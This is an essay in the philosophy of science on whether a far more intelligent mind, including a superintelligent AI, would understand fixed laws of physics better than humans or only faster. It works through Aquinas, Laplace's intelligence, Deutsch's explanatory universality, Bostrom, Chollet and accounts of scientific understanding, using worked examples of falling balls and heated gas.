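# Whether a smarter mind would understand fixed physical laws more deeply

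## What it means to understand a law once it is fixed

A law of physics is a mathematical statement of a regularity in nature, such as the rule that relates the force on a body to its acceleration. Many physicists hope for a finite set of such laws that is complete and correct for everything it covers. Here, "fixed laws" means such a set. Nobody has one for the whole of nature, and the physicist Claus Kiefer (2014), in *On the Concept of Law in Physics*, leaves open whether anybody will. If people and a far more intelligent mind had the same fixed laws, would that mind understand them better, or would it only get answers out of them sooner? The question belongs to epistemology (the study of knowledge) and the philosophy of science. We assume the laws are complete until near the end, where we examine that assumption.

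In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked the more general question of whether one person can understand the same thing better than another (*Summa Theologiae*, part I, question 85, article 7). Like his other articles, this one opens with arguments against the answer he will give.

The main objection comes from Augustine, who wrote nearly nine centuries before Aquinas. In a text translated into French as *L'un peut-il comprendre une chose moins qu'une autre*, he reasons that anyone who understands a thing otherwise than as it is is mistaken about it, and that whoever is mistaken does not understand the point on which he is mistaken. So nobody understands a thing except as it is. Augustine concludes that there is a perfect understanding that cannot be surpassed, that the understanding of a thing does not run through infinite degrees, and that no one can understand it more than anyone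 else. Aquinas adds a related objection that truth is a kind of equality between thought and thing, and equality does not come in degrees.

Augustine's argument has some force for a law of physics. Two people who have copied the same correct equation are equally right, even if one is cleverer. But the argument deals only with error, so it doesn't account for someone who has made no mistakes about a thing and still understands it only a little.

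Aquinas begins his answer from experience, which he says shows that some people understand more deeply than others. For example, one person traces a conclusion back to its first principles, while another stops at its nearest causes. He then distinguishes two senses of "more". If "more" describes the thing understood, Augustine is right, because understanding a thing as other than it is would be a mistake. If "more" describes the person who understands, one person can understand the same thing better than another because he has a greater power of understanding, just as a man with better eyes sees the same object better. Aquinas finds two sources of this greater power. One is the intellect itself, whose quality he ties to the body (he cites Aristotle's remark that people with soft flesh have apt minds). The other is the lower powers that the intellect draws on, such as imagination and memory.

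Aquinas's distinction is easy to apply to fixed laws. The equations are the same for every reader, so any difference in understanding must lie in the reader. It is harder to say what that difference is, because Aquinas's comparison and his example suggest different answers. Better eyesight gives a clearer view of the same object, but someone who traces a conclusion back to first principles also learns what the conclusion rests on. The article does not settle whether better understanding means a firmer grasp of one truth or knowledge of more truths, and much of the modern disagreement depends on that question.

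### One law and a dropped ball

An example from school physics is enough to fix the vocabulary. Someone lets go of a ball 20 metres above the ground. Newton's second law equates the force on the ball with its mass times its acceleration. The force is the ball's weight, which is also proportional to its mass, so the mass cancels and every ball has the same acceleration. As NASA's *Motion of Free Falling Object* gives it, that acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared at sea level, if one ignores the air. Writing *h* for the height, *t* for the time and *g* for 9.8, the law for this case is

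d²*h*/d*t*² = −*g*

This equation does not specify the height of 20 metres, or even imply that there is a ball. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) described laws of nature as conditional statements. Classical mechanics gives the accelerations of bodies if their positions are known, but not whether the bodies exist, where they are now or how fast they are moving. Those further facts are the initial conditions. Kiefer explains that because the equation contains a second derivative in time, both a position and a velocity at one moment are needed. Here they are a height of 20 metres and a velocity of zero.

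A solution is a formula that satisfies the law and gives the height at every moment of the fall. For a starting height *h*₀ and a starting upward velocity *v*₀ it is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ + *v*₀*t* − ½*gt*²

With the ball's initial conditions, this becomes 20 − 4.9*t*², which reaches zero when *t* is the square root of 20/4.9, or about 2.02 seconds. NASA lists a fall of 19.6 metres after two seconds, which agrees. The same law with different initial conditions gives 1.57 seconds if the ball is thrown downward at 5 metres per second and 2.59 seconds if it is thrown upward at that speed.

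A consequence of a law is any statement that follows from it by mathematics alone, whether or not anyone has worked it out. One example is that a ball dropped from 20 metres lands after 2.02 seconds. Some consequences cover all falls from rest, such as the fact that falling from four times the height takes twice as long. NASA's table gives total distances of 4.9, 19.6, 44.1 and 78.4 metres after one, two, three and four seconds, so the distances covered within each second are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. This pattern also follows from the equation, but a person could use the equation for years without noticing it.

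### Four things that "understanding the laws" may mean

Some of the dispute about smarter minds comes from the word "understand", which people use for at least four different achievements.

The least demanding kind of understanding is knowing the equations. A student who can write down d²*h*/d*t*² = −*g* and say what the letters stand for has it. If we assume the laws are fixed, people have this kind of understanding in full, and no mind could improve on it.

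Knowing a law is different from knowing its consequences, because a short equation can have endlessly many. Richard Feynman (1964) gave two examples in *Seeking New Laws*, a lecture at Cornell University. Hideki Yukawa guessed a theory of nuclear forces in 1934, but the mathematics was so hard that for a long time nobody could compute what it implied. And when physicists found that some metals conduct electricity without resistance at low temperature, it was not obvious at first that this followed from the known laws, and somebody had to work out that it did. In both cases people had the equations but lacked something that most of us would count as understanding.

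People also speak of understanding when someone sees how a law's consequences are connected. In the earlier example, a ball is thrown once up and once down, each time at 5 metres per second, and it hits the ground at 20.4 metres per second both times. A person can calculate both landing speeds correctly and think the match is a coincidence. Another person sees that the ball thrown upward passes its starting point on the way down at 5 metres per second, and that the two motions are the same from there, so they know the landing speeds will agree without calculating them. The physicist Paul Dirac reportedly used this kind of test. In a remark that the quotation site Today in Science History takes from a book by Frank Wilczek and Betsy Devine, he says he understands an equation when he can predict properties of its solutions without solving it.

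Understanding a law may not be a separate achievement from knowing its consequences. Feynman told his audience that what people call understanding a law is just a way of holding it in mind "so as to guess quickly at consequences". If so, the insight about the two throws is a shortcut, and a mind that could calculate fast enough would not need it. Alternatively, the insight may be worth having for itself, in which case a person who has both numbers but doesn't know why they match is still missing something, however quickly they got the numbers.

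Feynman did not wholly favor calculation, though. Later in the lecture he imagines a Mayan astronomer who predicts eclipses by arithmetic without knowing what the moon is. A student suggests that balls of rock might be moving around in the sky, and the astronomer dismisses the idea because the arithmetic is more accurate. Most readers will feel that the student's idea has merit. But the example doesn't quite show one law understood in two ways, since the astronomer has a recipe for dates and the student has the beginnings of a different theory. The two thrown balls are a cleaner case for the present question because both people have the same law.

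Last, "understanding the laws" may mean knowing why they hold. Someone who knows every consequence of the law of gravity may still wonder why that law holds and not some other. In *Strong Determinism* (2022), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen treats this as a question for metaphysics, because physics uses its fundamental laws to explain other things and has nothing deeper with which to explain the laws themselves. He sketches two positions. In the first, which descends from David Hume, the laws are the best short summary of everything that happens, so the events explain why the laws are what they are. In the second, the laws govern events and have no deeper explanation. If the second is right, there is no answer for a smarter mind to find.

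### What would be left for Laplace's intelligence

The limiting case of a smarter mind is one that has no trouble with calculation at all. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described such a mind in 1814, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (the English translation dates from 1902). He imagines an intelligence that knows, for one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. It would take in the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom in one formula. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as present to it as the past. In the terms of the dropped ball, the intelligence has the laws, the initial conditions of the whole universe, and the solution. (The "situation" of things must include their velocities, since a ball 20 metres up may be on its way up or down.)

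Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, though he saw astronomy as a faint likeness of it. Alexis Clairaut, for example, had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet, and predicted that it would come closest to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* calls it a complete mistake to credit Laplace with a dream of perfect predictability. The premise that the present state of the world and the laws allow only one future is also in dispute. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) argues against it, and Wigner points out that the laws physicists have had since quantum mechanics give only probabilities. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use Laplace's passage to ask how much a superintelligent AI could foresee. The question about understanding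 is whether such an intelligence, if it existed, would have anything left to understand, and that does not depend on whether it could exist.

Laplace's intelligence would have the equations and the course of every fall that happens, and it could use the same analysis to work out falls that never happen. But it might not see how these falls are related. A complete record of events includes every fall from 20 metres and every fall from 80, but the fact that the longer fall takes twice as long is not itself an event. The intelligence could notice this fact, but Laplace's description gives it no reason to.

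Wigner came close to saying that a mind with complete knowledge of the world would have no reason to use physical laws. His Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), calls the clean separation of laws from initial conditions the surprising discovery of Newton's age. In an extract reprinted in Brading and Castellani's *Classic texts* (2009), he described the separation as an artifice. The world is too complicated for the human mind to understand completely, so people attribute the complication to accident and keep a region in which simple laws hold. A mind without that limitation might not need the artifice. In another passage, quoted by Today in Science History, Wigner wrote that with complete knowledge of all events everywhere, there would be "no use for the laws of physics". He allowed that the laws might still give some pleasure, and perhaps amazement,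 but they would add no information.

That concession is odd, because an intelligence that already knows every event seems to have nothing left to be amazed at. Either the amazement is only a feeling, or there is something to grasp in a law that is not a fact about any particular event. Someone who takes Feynman's deflationary view can accept the first answer, but someone who thinks the second person in the example of the two throws knows something extra will want the other.

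Calculation would not help the intelligence understand why the laws hold. Chen considers an extreme kind of theory, which he calls strongly deterministic, whose laws permit exactly one history of the universe. In principle, one could deduce everything that ever happens from those laws alone, without observing initial conditions. Even then, he notes, the question of why the laws are what they are would remain.

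Laplace thus places the human mind infinitely far from the intelligence he imagines, but he describes it as falling short only in data and power of analysis. People who think about much smarter minds disagree over whether a mind can fall short in any other way. One view is that minds differ only, or almost only, in speed and memory, and that any mind able to create explanations can, given enough of both, understand whatever can be understood. This is the physicist David Deutsch's thesis of explanatory universality. A second view is that the same law can be understood better or worse, even by minds that all have it right, and several philosophers have tried to say what the degrees consist of. A third view is that some understanding may require concepts that humans cannot form, however much extra time they have.

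## The view that a smarter mind would only be faster

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, has defended explanatory universality in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in many interviews. If he is right, a person differs from a far smarter mind roughly as an old computer differs from a new one. He divides his argument into a hardware part and a software part, and the hardware part is much better supported.

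### Two kinds of universality

The hardware half starts from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and showed that one such machine can imitate all the others. It reads a description of the other machine from its tape and works out, step by step, what that machine would do. A computer with this ability is called universal. It may be very slow, but with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can.

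Deutsch regards this as a fact about physics as well as mathematics. In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall, he said that visitors from Alpha Centauri could have computers that are faster than ours and have more memory, "but that's it". He acknowledged that this might not hold if quantum theory is wrong.

He then argues that the brain is a universal computer too. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says that the brain's only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He also argues that a device could replace any special organ that a smarter mind had and we lacked. He imagines a person born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest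 of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and adjusted the right chemicals would do the same job.

So far, the argument shows at most that a brain could run a smarter mind's program, not that the brain's owner would understand anything as a result. Someone could follow a long list of instructions for writing and erasing symbols and end up with "2.02" without knowing that the symbols describe a falling ball. They would have done the calculation without learning anything about falling.

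Deutsch doesn't equate computing with understanding, though critics sometimes offer examples like this to refute him. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he describes chess programs, which run on universal computers but in his view have no idea what they are doing. He also told Patel he would guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. So he thinks the ape already has more or less adequate hardware but lacks the program.

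The software half of the argument is about that program. Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all such processes work in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticizing the guesses. An explanation in this sense does more than produce numbers. Newton did not know the value of the constant in his theory of gravity. Henry Cavendish's experiment later supplied it, but Deutsch told Naval that the explanation stayed the same. Deutsch calls a mind that can guess and criticize in this way about any subject a "universal explainer," and he thinks people are universal explainers.

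The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no machine could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers as arbitrary as an appeal to the supernatural.

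The second half of this dilemma is weak. Rees only has to claim that some things are inexplicable to us, not that anything is inexplicable to every possible mind. Treating these as the same claim assumes that people can understand any explanation that some mind can understand, which is the point in dispute.

Deutsch's other reason is that the abilities that make up human thought seem to him to have arrived together, in one jump, and he knows of no plausible argument that they come in separate levels. But in the book he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he admits that intermediate levels are conceivable. When Patel asked what could falsify his belief that all interesting problems are soluble, he said that it is a philosophical theory and no experiment could. So explanatory universality is a conjecture, unlike computational universality, which rests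 on a theorem and some well-tested physics.

### Patel's objection from adult literacy

Patel pressed Deutsch on whether the conjecture holds even among humans. He cited a national survey of adult literacy in which, by his account, 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level. People at that level cannot find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain or invent quantum computing and, if not, whether the theory of universal explainers must be wrong.

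Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage severe enough to prevent such tasks, but that a figure as high as 24 percent is "definitely" a matter of software. He said that Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because Hall doesn't want it enough to learn it, not because his brain prevents it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, he said, had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks people who cannot read a license are in a similar position, except that they would have to learn much of a culture as well as a language.

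Patel still found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that twins share and researchers have never measured. Patel answered that parents in separate families would all have to pick up on this unidentified trait and respond to it in the same way.

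Patel has the stronger argument about twins, since Deutsch gives no evidence that such a trait exists. But explanatory universality doesn't depend on who is right about twins. If genes made one person learn ten times more slowly than another, both might still be able to understand the same things eventually. The Mandarin reply is more troubling for the thesis. If someone fails to understand something, one can always say that they didn't want to enough, so it is hard to see what failure would count against Deutsch.

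### Faster minds and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence, a distinction that would matter little if Deutsch's argument is right. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and it need not be faster at the tasks humans can do. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals.

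A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. It could fit all the years since Newton published his laws of motion in 1687 into about three hours. In a collection of his remarks at organism.earth, Bostrom says a simulated brain running ten thousand times as fast as a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That is about right, since a four-year doctorate would take three and a half hours at that speed.

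A fast mind would find the outside world very slow. At a million times human pace, one second would feel like eleven and a half days, and a one-day experiment would feel like more than 2,700 years. That would be a severe handicap in most of science, but it matters much less if the laws are fixed, because their consequences can be derived without waiting for experiments. So the question of fixed laws favors pure speed about as much as any question in science could.

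Quality is harder to define than speed. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", but they don't specify what the quality is. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a given factor. Still, the animal analogy is somewhat persuasive, since a chimpanzee sped up a million times would presumably not discover quantum theory. Deutsch can agree, because he thinks the chimpanzee lacks the program for explaining things. He and Bostrom disagree about whether another program could surpass ours as ours surpasses the chimpanzee's.

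Bostrom also holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so all of them can indirectly do the same tasks. A fast mind could design a better one, for instance. This sounds close to Deutsch's view, but it is a claim about getting tasks done. If people built a machine that understood something they did not, they would not necessarily understand it themselves.

### Chollet's argument from tools

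The AI researcher François Chollet also argues that machines will not far surpass people, but for a different reason. In posts from March 2026, which the blogger Noah Smith reproduces in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations. He says this ratio has an upper bound, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference. He thinks smart humans are not quite at the bound. Machines will have greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he says these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

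The part about tools resembles Deutsch's hardware argument, but Deutsch's claim is about range, meaning what a mind could ever understand, and Chollet's is about efficiency. Someone who needs a thousand examples where another person needs ten has a poor conversion ratio but might still understand everything eventually. A mind might also learn with perfect efficiency within a limited set of concepts and be unable to go beyond it.

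Chollet's claim is also more modest than Deutsch's. By saying "mostly," he allows for some machine advantages that tools don't give people, and he grants that machines could be a little more intelligent even apart from speed and memory. Deutsch makes no such exceptions, but he relies on future technology that would speed up human thought itself, while Chollet can point to notebooks and computers that people already have.

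Chollet had already written in an earlier essay, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that human intelligence is largely contained in our civilization rather than in our brains. If so, it is fair to compare a powerful machine with all of humanity and its libraries and computers. That may be right as a comparison of abilities, but it is less clear that humanity and its libraries can understand a law of physics in the sense that a person can.

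### What tools can and cannot add

Turing's universal machine has an unlimited supply of tape. Brains and real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking no person or real computer is universal. Defenders of the view reply that a universal machine needs only finite memory at any one time, as long as it can get more when it runs out, and people can make more paper or memory chips.

Patel raised the possibility that the universe contains only a finite amount of usable matter, which would limit this. Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit, but said that if there is one, it comes from cosmology and not from human brains. He seems right on this narrow point. A limit on usable matter would also apply to the smarter mind, so it would not show that the smarter mind can understand more kinds of things than we can.

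Deutsch also separates understanding a law from being able to calculate with it. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, he told Patel, physicists would write it as *f*(*x*). They would lose some predictions, but they could still understand the function's properties. So a mind could lack the memory for a calculation and still understand the law. This reply is less convincing if, as Feynman held, understanding a law just means being able to guess its consequences quickly, because that ability depends on speed and memory.

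Towell raises another difficulty, the limits of human memory, in reply to Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. A notebook provides storage, but people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but must still think about how they are related a few at a time. Towell infers that this person can't see a pattern that exists only among all 500 together. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on how many parts of the molecule affect each other at once.

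Computing a pattern that belongs only to a whole doesn't require holding the whole in mind at once. Suppose a list of 500 digits, each 0 or 1, is random except that the number of 1s is always even. Any 499 of the digits look completely random, so the pattern belongs only to the whole list. But a person can check it by going down the list and remembering only whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Computers work in much the same way, by combining a few numbers at a time and storing the results.

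Even so, Towell has a point about understanding. The person in this example knew what to look for, but someone who didn't would have to think of the pattern first. A mind able to survey all 500 digits at once might well think of patterns that we would not. Deutsch would answer that we can add working memory to our brains as well as use more paper. AlphaFold doesn't settle the matter, because predicting a protein's shape is not the same as explaining it.

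A related worry is that a large enough difference in quantity amounts to a difference in kind. If a machine performs a million billion operations per second, a person working through them by hand, at one per second, would need about 32 million years to cover one second of its activity. It is true that this person can "in principle" do whatever the machine does, but that is not very informative. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence concerns what humans can do in practice, and by that standard a sufficiently fast mind could count as a better one.

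Defenders have two replies. One, from Deutsch, is that technology can equalize speed and memory. The other is that nobody has to repeat all the work. A student can learn in an hour why a dropped ball takes twice as long to fall four times as far, though people took a very long time to work this out. If explanations are usually much shorter than the search that produced them, a slow mind can understand what a fast one discovers.

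This second reply is the more useful, because it applies to people as they are. But it depends on what the fast mind finds. Nothing guarantees that every consequence of the laws has a short explanation, and for a sufficiently long one the gap would remain until someone sped the human up. (Some calculations also grow so quickly that no realistic increase in speed is enough, for people or for machines.)

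The strongest objection to Deutsch's argument is that a person who reasons with the help of tools may not have the understanding themselves. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One could conclude that the understanding belongs to Einstein and the pencil together, and that Einstein alone still lacks it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man doesn't understand Chinese, even if the room as a whole somehow does.

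There is a good reply for pencils. Einstein uses the pencil to keep track of the intermediate steps, and the results that matter go back into his head, where he can reason with them further. For brain implants, defenders can use Deutsch's case of the person born unable to love. If a device is connected to the rest of the brain just as the missing part would have been, there seems to be no reason to call it a tool rather than part of the person.

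It is less clear whether a person understands something when the addition does the explaining. Deutsch's remarks about apes raise this difficulty for his own view. He told Patel that putting a human program into an ape's brain would be highly immoral, because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. This new person, rather than the ape, would come to understand quantum theory. If people could grasp a smarter mind's ideas only by having their own program replaced in this way, they would be no better off than the ape. A review of *The Beginning of Infinity* at Fourmilab lists our intellectually superior descendants among the tools by which humans might explain everything, but it is hard to say in what sense humans would then be doing the explaining.

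So Deutsch needs a stronger claim than that brains can run any program. He needs explanatory universality, the claim that the program people already have can reach any explanation by learning, and that the learner remains the same person throughout. Turing's theorem does not establish this.

### What the view predicts

If explanatory universality is true, a smarter mind could in principle teach people everything it understands about the fixed laws, given enough time. It may reach that understanding first, perhaps thousands of years before people would have reached it on their own.

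Deutsch thinks that a teacher cannot hand over a finished idea, because learners have to guess at what the teacher means and correct their guesses, which takes the same creativity as discovery. Chollet agrees on this point. In a remark from October 2025 that Willison reproduces, he says that to really understand a concept, you have to "invent" it yourself in some capacity. So the view predicts that able and willing learners will keep making progress with a stronger mind's explanations and will eventually understand them for themselves, rather than take the results on trust. It doesn't predict that the explanations will be easy to follow, or that most people will make the effort.

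For example, Terence Tao used AI to help him understand an AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Such a success fits Deutsch's view, but it also fits the view that some ideas are beyond us and this was not one of them. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence against Deutsch's view, especially if good students with a patient AI teacher got stuck at the same place and more time didn't help. Deutsch could still say that they needed even longer or weren't motivated enough, but he would have to rely on these explanations more often as the failures accumulated.

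## The view that one law can be understood better or worse

Deutsch's thesis concerns what a mind could eventually understand, so it allows that two people who both understand a law may not yet understand it equally well. Most philosophers who write about understanding think such differences are common, but they disagree about what better understanding consists of. Some say it is more knowledge, either of explanations or of how they fit together. Others say it is being able to do more with the theory. Their definitions mostly concern phenomena, such as an object falling or pressure rising, so understanding a law better means better understanding the phenomena it covers.

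### Two explanations of a falling cannonball

A cannonball dropped from 20 metres lands at 19.8 metres per second. One explanation uses force. Gravity accelerates the ball at 9.8 metres per second squared for 2.02 seconds, and multiplying the two gives 19.8. Another explanation uses energy. A ball of mass *m* has potential energy *mgh* at the top and kinetic energy ½*mv*² at the bottom, and setting the two equal gives a speed of √(2*gh*), which is also 19.8. The philosophers Hubert and Malfatti (2023) use a cannonball in *Towards Ideal Understanding* to argue that a person may know both explanations without realizing that one follows from the other.

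The derivation takes one step. Newton's law for the ball equates *m* d*v*/d*t* with −*mg*. Multiply both sides by the velocity *v*, which is also the rate at which the height changes. The left side becomes the rate of change of ½*mv*², and the right side becomes minus the rate of change of *mgh*. So

d/d*t* (½*mv*² + *mgh*) = 0

and the total energy stays the same throughout the fall.

Someone who learns this derivation predicts the same landing speeds as before, but she understands them better. The velocity appears in the total only as a square, so its direction makes no difference, which is another reason why the two thrown balls in the earlier example land equally fast. She can also see when the energy explanation needs correcting. Air resistance adds another force to Newton's equation, and the same multiplication then shows that the total shrinks as the ball moves. The ball thrown upward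 travels farther through the air, so it lands at a slightly lower speed. A person who had learned the two explanations as separate recipes would have to learn separately that air resistance reduces the total.

In *Understanding Phenomena*, the philosopher Christoph Kelp (2015) counts links like this one as part of understanding. He defines maximal understanding of a phenomenon as "fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge" of it. Knowledge is fully comprehensive if it includes everything there is to know about the phenomenon, including its place among other phenomena. It is well connected if the person's beliefs are based on one another in the way the facts support and explain one another. The closer someone comes to this maximum, the better she understands the phenomenon.

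An example with litmus paper shows why Kelp adds the second requirement. Suppose a person knows that a liquid turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, and that the liquid is an acid. She heard each fact from a different informant, in a different language, and has never put them together. She believes the liquid is an acid because someone told her so, not because the paper turned red. Kelp thinks she understands very little. More facts might not help her, even facts about how the others are connected, because she could keep those separate too.

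On this account, a smarter mind could still understand fixed laws much more deeply, by knowing more of their consequences and connecting more of them. Understanding has a maximum by definition, though no finite mind could reach it if the consequences are endless.

That makes it hard to say what "closer to the top" means. If we simply count facts, every finite mind is infinitely far from the top, and learning a thousand more facts brings it no nearer. Kelp offers no measure. He says it is tempting to distinguish breadth of understanding from depth, but leaves the details for later. So if one mind knows more about falling and another has connected its knowledge better, his definition doesn't rank them. This matters less when one mind knows everything the other knows, and more, and has connected it better, because that mind should rank higher on any reasonable measure. A much smarter mind that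 studied the same laws could easily meet that condition.

Kareem Khalifa's 2017 account starts by comparing how well different people understand something. He calls the correct explanations of a phenomenon and the relations among them its "explanatory nexus." As Hubert and Malfatti quote him, one person understands why something happens better than another if, other things being equal, she grasps this nexus more completely. She also understands better if her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge, which for Khalifa comes from considering the possible explanations, comparing them, and believing the best one. Two people can therefore know the same explanation while one understands the phenomenon better, because only she has ruled out the alternatives.

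One of Kelp's examples supports this last idea, although he uses it against an earlier version of Khalifa's theory. A student learns that a falling object's acceleration does not depend on its mass. Later she hears Aristotle's contrary view and can't tell which to accept. Then she learns Galileo's thought experiment, in which someone ties a light ball to a heavy one. If heavier things fell faster, the light ball should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy ball alone, so it should also fall faster. This contradiction rules out Aristotle's view. The student has the same correct explanation as before, yet it is hard to deny that she now understands falling better.

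Khalifa also defines the top of the scale. A person ideally understands why something happens if nobody could possibly understand it better. This definition doesn't guarantee that such a person could exist, just as the phrase "the largest number" doesn't guarantee that there is one. If for every possible mind there is another that would grasp a little more of the nexus, then nobody could ideally understand even a falling ball. A smarter mind would understand it better than we do, but there might always be a still smarter one that understood it better still.

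### Why a heated gas pushes harder

Now take a gas in a rigid, sealed container. Someone heats it, and the pressure rises. A person with the right formulas can calculate by how much. University of Central Florida's *Chapter 13 Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* gives two expressions for the pressure *P* times the volume *V*:

*PV* = *NkT* and *PV* = ⅓*Nm*⟨*v*²⟩

Here *N* is the number of molecules, *m* is the mass of each, ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of their squared speeds, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and *k* is a constant. Heating the gas from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius raises *T* from 293 to 313, an increase of about 7 percent. The volume and the number of molecules stay the same, so the pressure also rises by about 7 percent.

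Another person sees, without using either formula, that the pressure must rise. She knows that a gas consists of moving molecules and that heating makes them move faster. As the University of Calgary's *The Kinetic-Molecular Theory Explains the Behavior of Gases, Part I* explains, faster molecules hit the walls more often and with more force. She can also see roughly why the second formula contains the square of the speed. If every molecule moves 10 percent faster, there are 10 percent more hits and each is 10 percent harder, so the pressure rises by about 21 percent. If somebody replaces one wall with a sliding piston, she can see that it will move outward until the hits on it are rare enough for the air outside to balance them.

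In 2005, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks made this ability their test of whether a theory is intelligible. On their account, scientists find a theory intelligible in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of the theory without exact calculation. They understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory and the explanation is consistent and fits what they observe. The quoted phrase is de Regt's, as given in *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his later book. The test for intelligibility is close to what Dirac said about his equations, but de Regt says in a 2025 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, that he took the idea from a remark in Werner Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relations.

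On this account, intelligibility depends on the person as well as the theory. In the 1920s, Erwin Schrödinger complained in print that Heisenberg's abstract mathematical version of quantum mechanics was unintelligible. Schrödinger believed that to understand an atom, one must be able to picture it in space and time. De Regt told Brain Inspired that he regards such pictures as tools that help many people use a theory, though other tools can help too. So one mind may find a law intelligible and another may not, without either being mistaken about the law.

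A smarter mind might do very well on de Regt and Dieks's test, seeing how water will swirl behind a rock as easily as we see why a heated gas pushes harder. It is less clear whether a mind that could calculate instantly would have any use for this sort of insight. The test sets a minimum for a given purpose but no maximum, so someone who meets it can always try to foresee more of the theory's consequences.

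But is it a test of understanding? Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, argues that it really tests problem solving. He imagines a person who can follow an explanation of why a plane stays in the air, and can see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but is hopeless at deriving anything herself. He thinks that she understands why the plane stays up. One could reply that de Regt asks only for rough, qualitative predictions, such as that a faster plane gets more lift. Newman answers that this is too little for scientific understanding. (He adds that lift increases linearly with speed. In fact it increases with the square of the speed, other things being equal, which illustrates how someone can have the right qualitative idea and the wrong formula.)

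Newman wants something in between, which he calls comprehension. A person comprehends an explanation when she builds a mental model of it and draws the right causal and logical inferences as she goes. Newman relies on the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who holds that comprehension is largely automatic, while problem solving requires a deliberate search.

If Newman is right, a mind that far surpasses us at solving problems with a law doesn't necessarily understand the law better, because a student who follows the solution may comprehend it just as well. That would fit Deutsch's view. However, Newman also describes a case that points the other way. A chess master can look at a board and simply see the next move, which a beginner would have to work out. On Kintsch's theory, this is more like ordinary comprehension than like solving a problem. A smarter mind might likewise comprehend at sight what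 the best physicists have to work out.

### Using a law and making sense of it

Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz were expert at using Newton's mechanics, but they could not accept his theory of gravity. They believed that bodies act on one another only by contact, and in his theory the sun pulls on the earth across empty space. De Regt says the theory lacked "metaphysical intelligibility" for them. Hubert and Malfatti prefer to say that Huygens and Leibniz found the theory perfectly intelligible, because they could use it, but that it did not fit their other beliefs.

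Fit is one of their five conditions for ideal understanding. On Hubert and Malfatti's account, a person ideally understands a phenomenon by means of a theory only if

- the theory represents the phenomenon accurately enough,
- the theory is intelligible to her,
- she is in a position to extract enough truths from it,
- she has reasonable grounds to endorse it, and
- it fits into her system of beliefs.

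If the laws are fixed and correct, everyone has an accurate theory, so a smarter mind could not improve its accuracy but could extract many more truths from it. Even people with perfect laws would often have to apply them through simplified models, such as ones that treat gas molecules as perfect spheres that exert no forces on each other at a distance. To learn something true from such a model, one has to know which parts of it to believe. A smarter mind might know this better than we do, or need less simplification.

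A smarter mind might also have better grounds for endorsing the laws. Hubert and Malfatti describe a doctor who, in January 2020, correctly diagnoses a cold after considering every illness she can think of. Her grounds are worse than she thinks, because she hasn't seen that day's alert that COVID-19 causes the same symptoms. People could likewise have the correct laws but overlook a rival theory that they ought to have ruled out, and that a smarter mind would have noticed and excluded.

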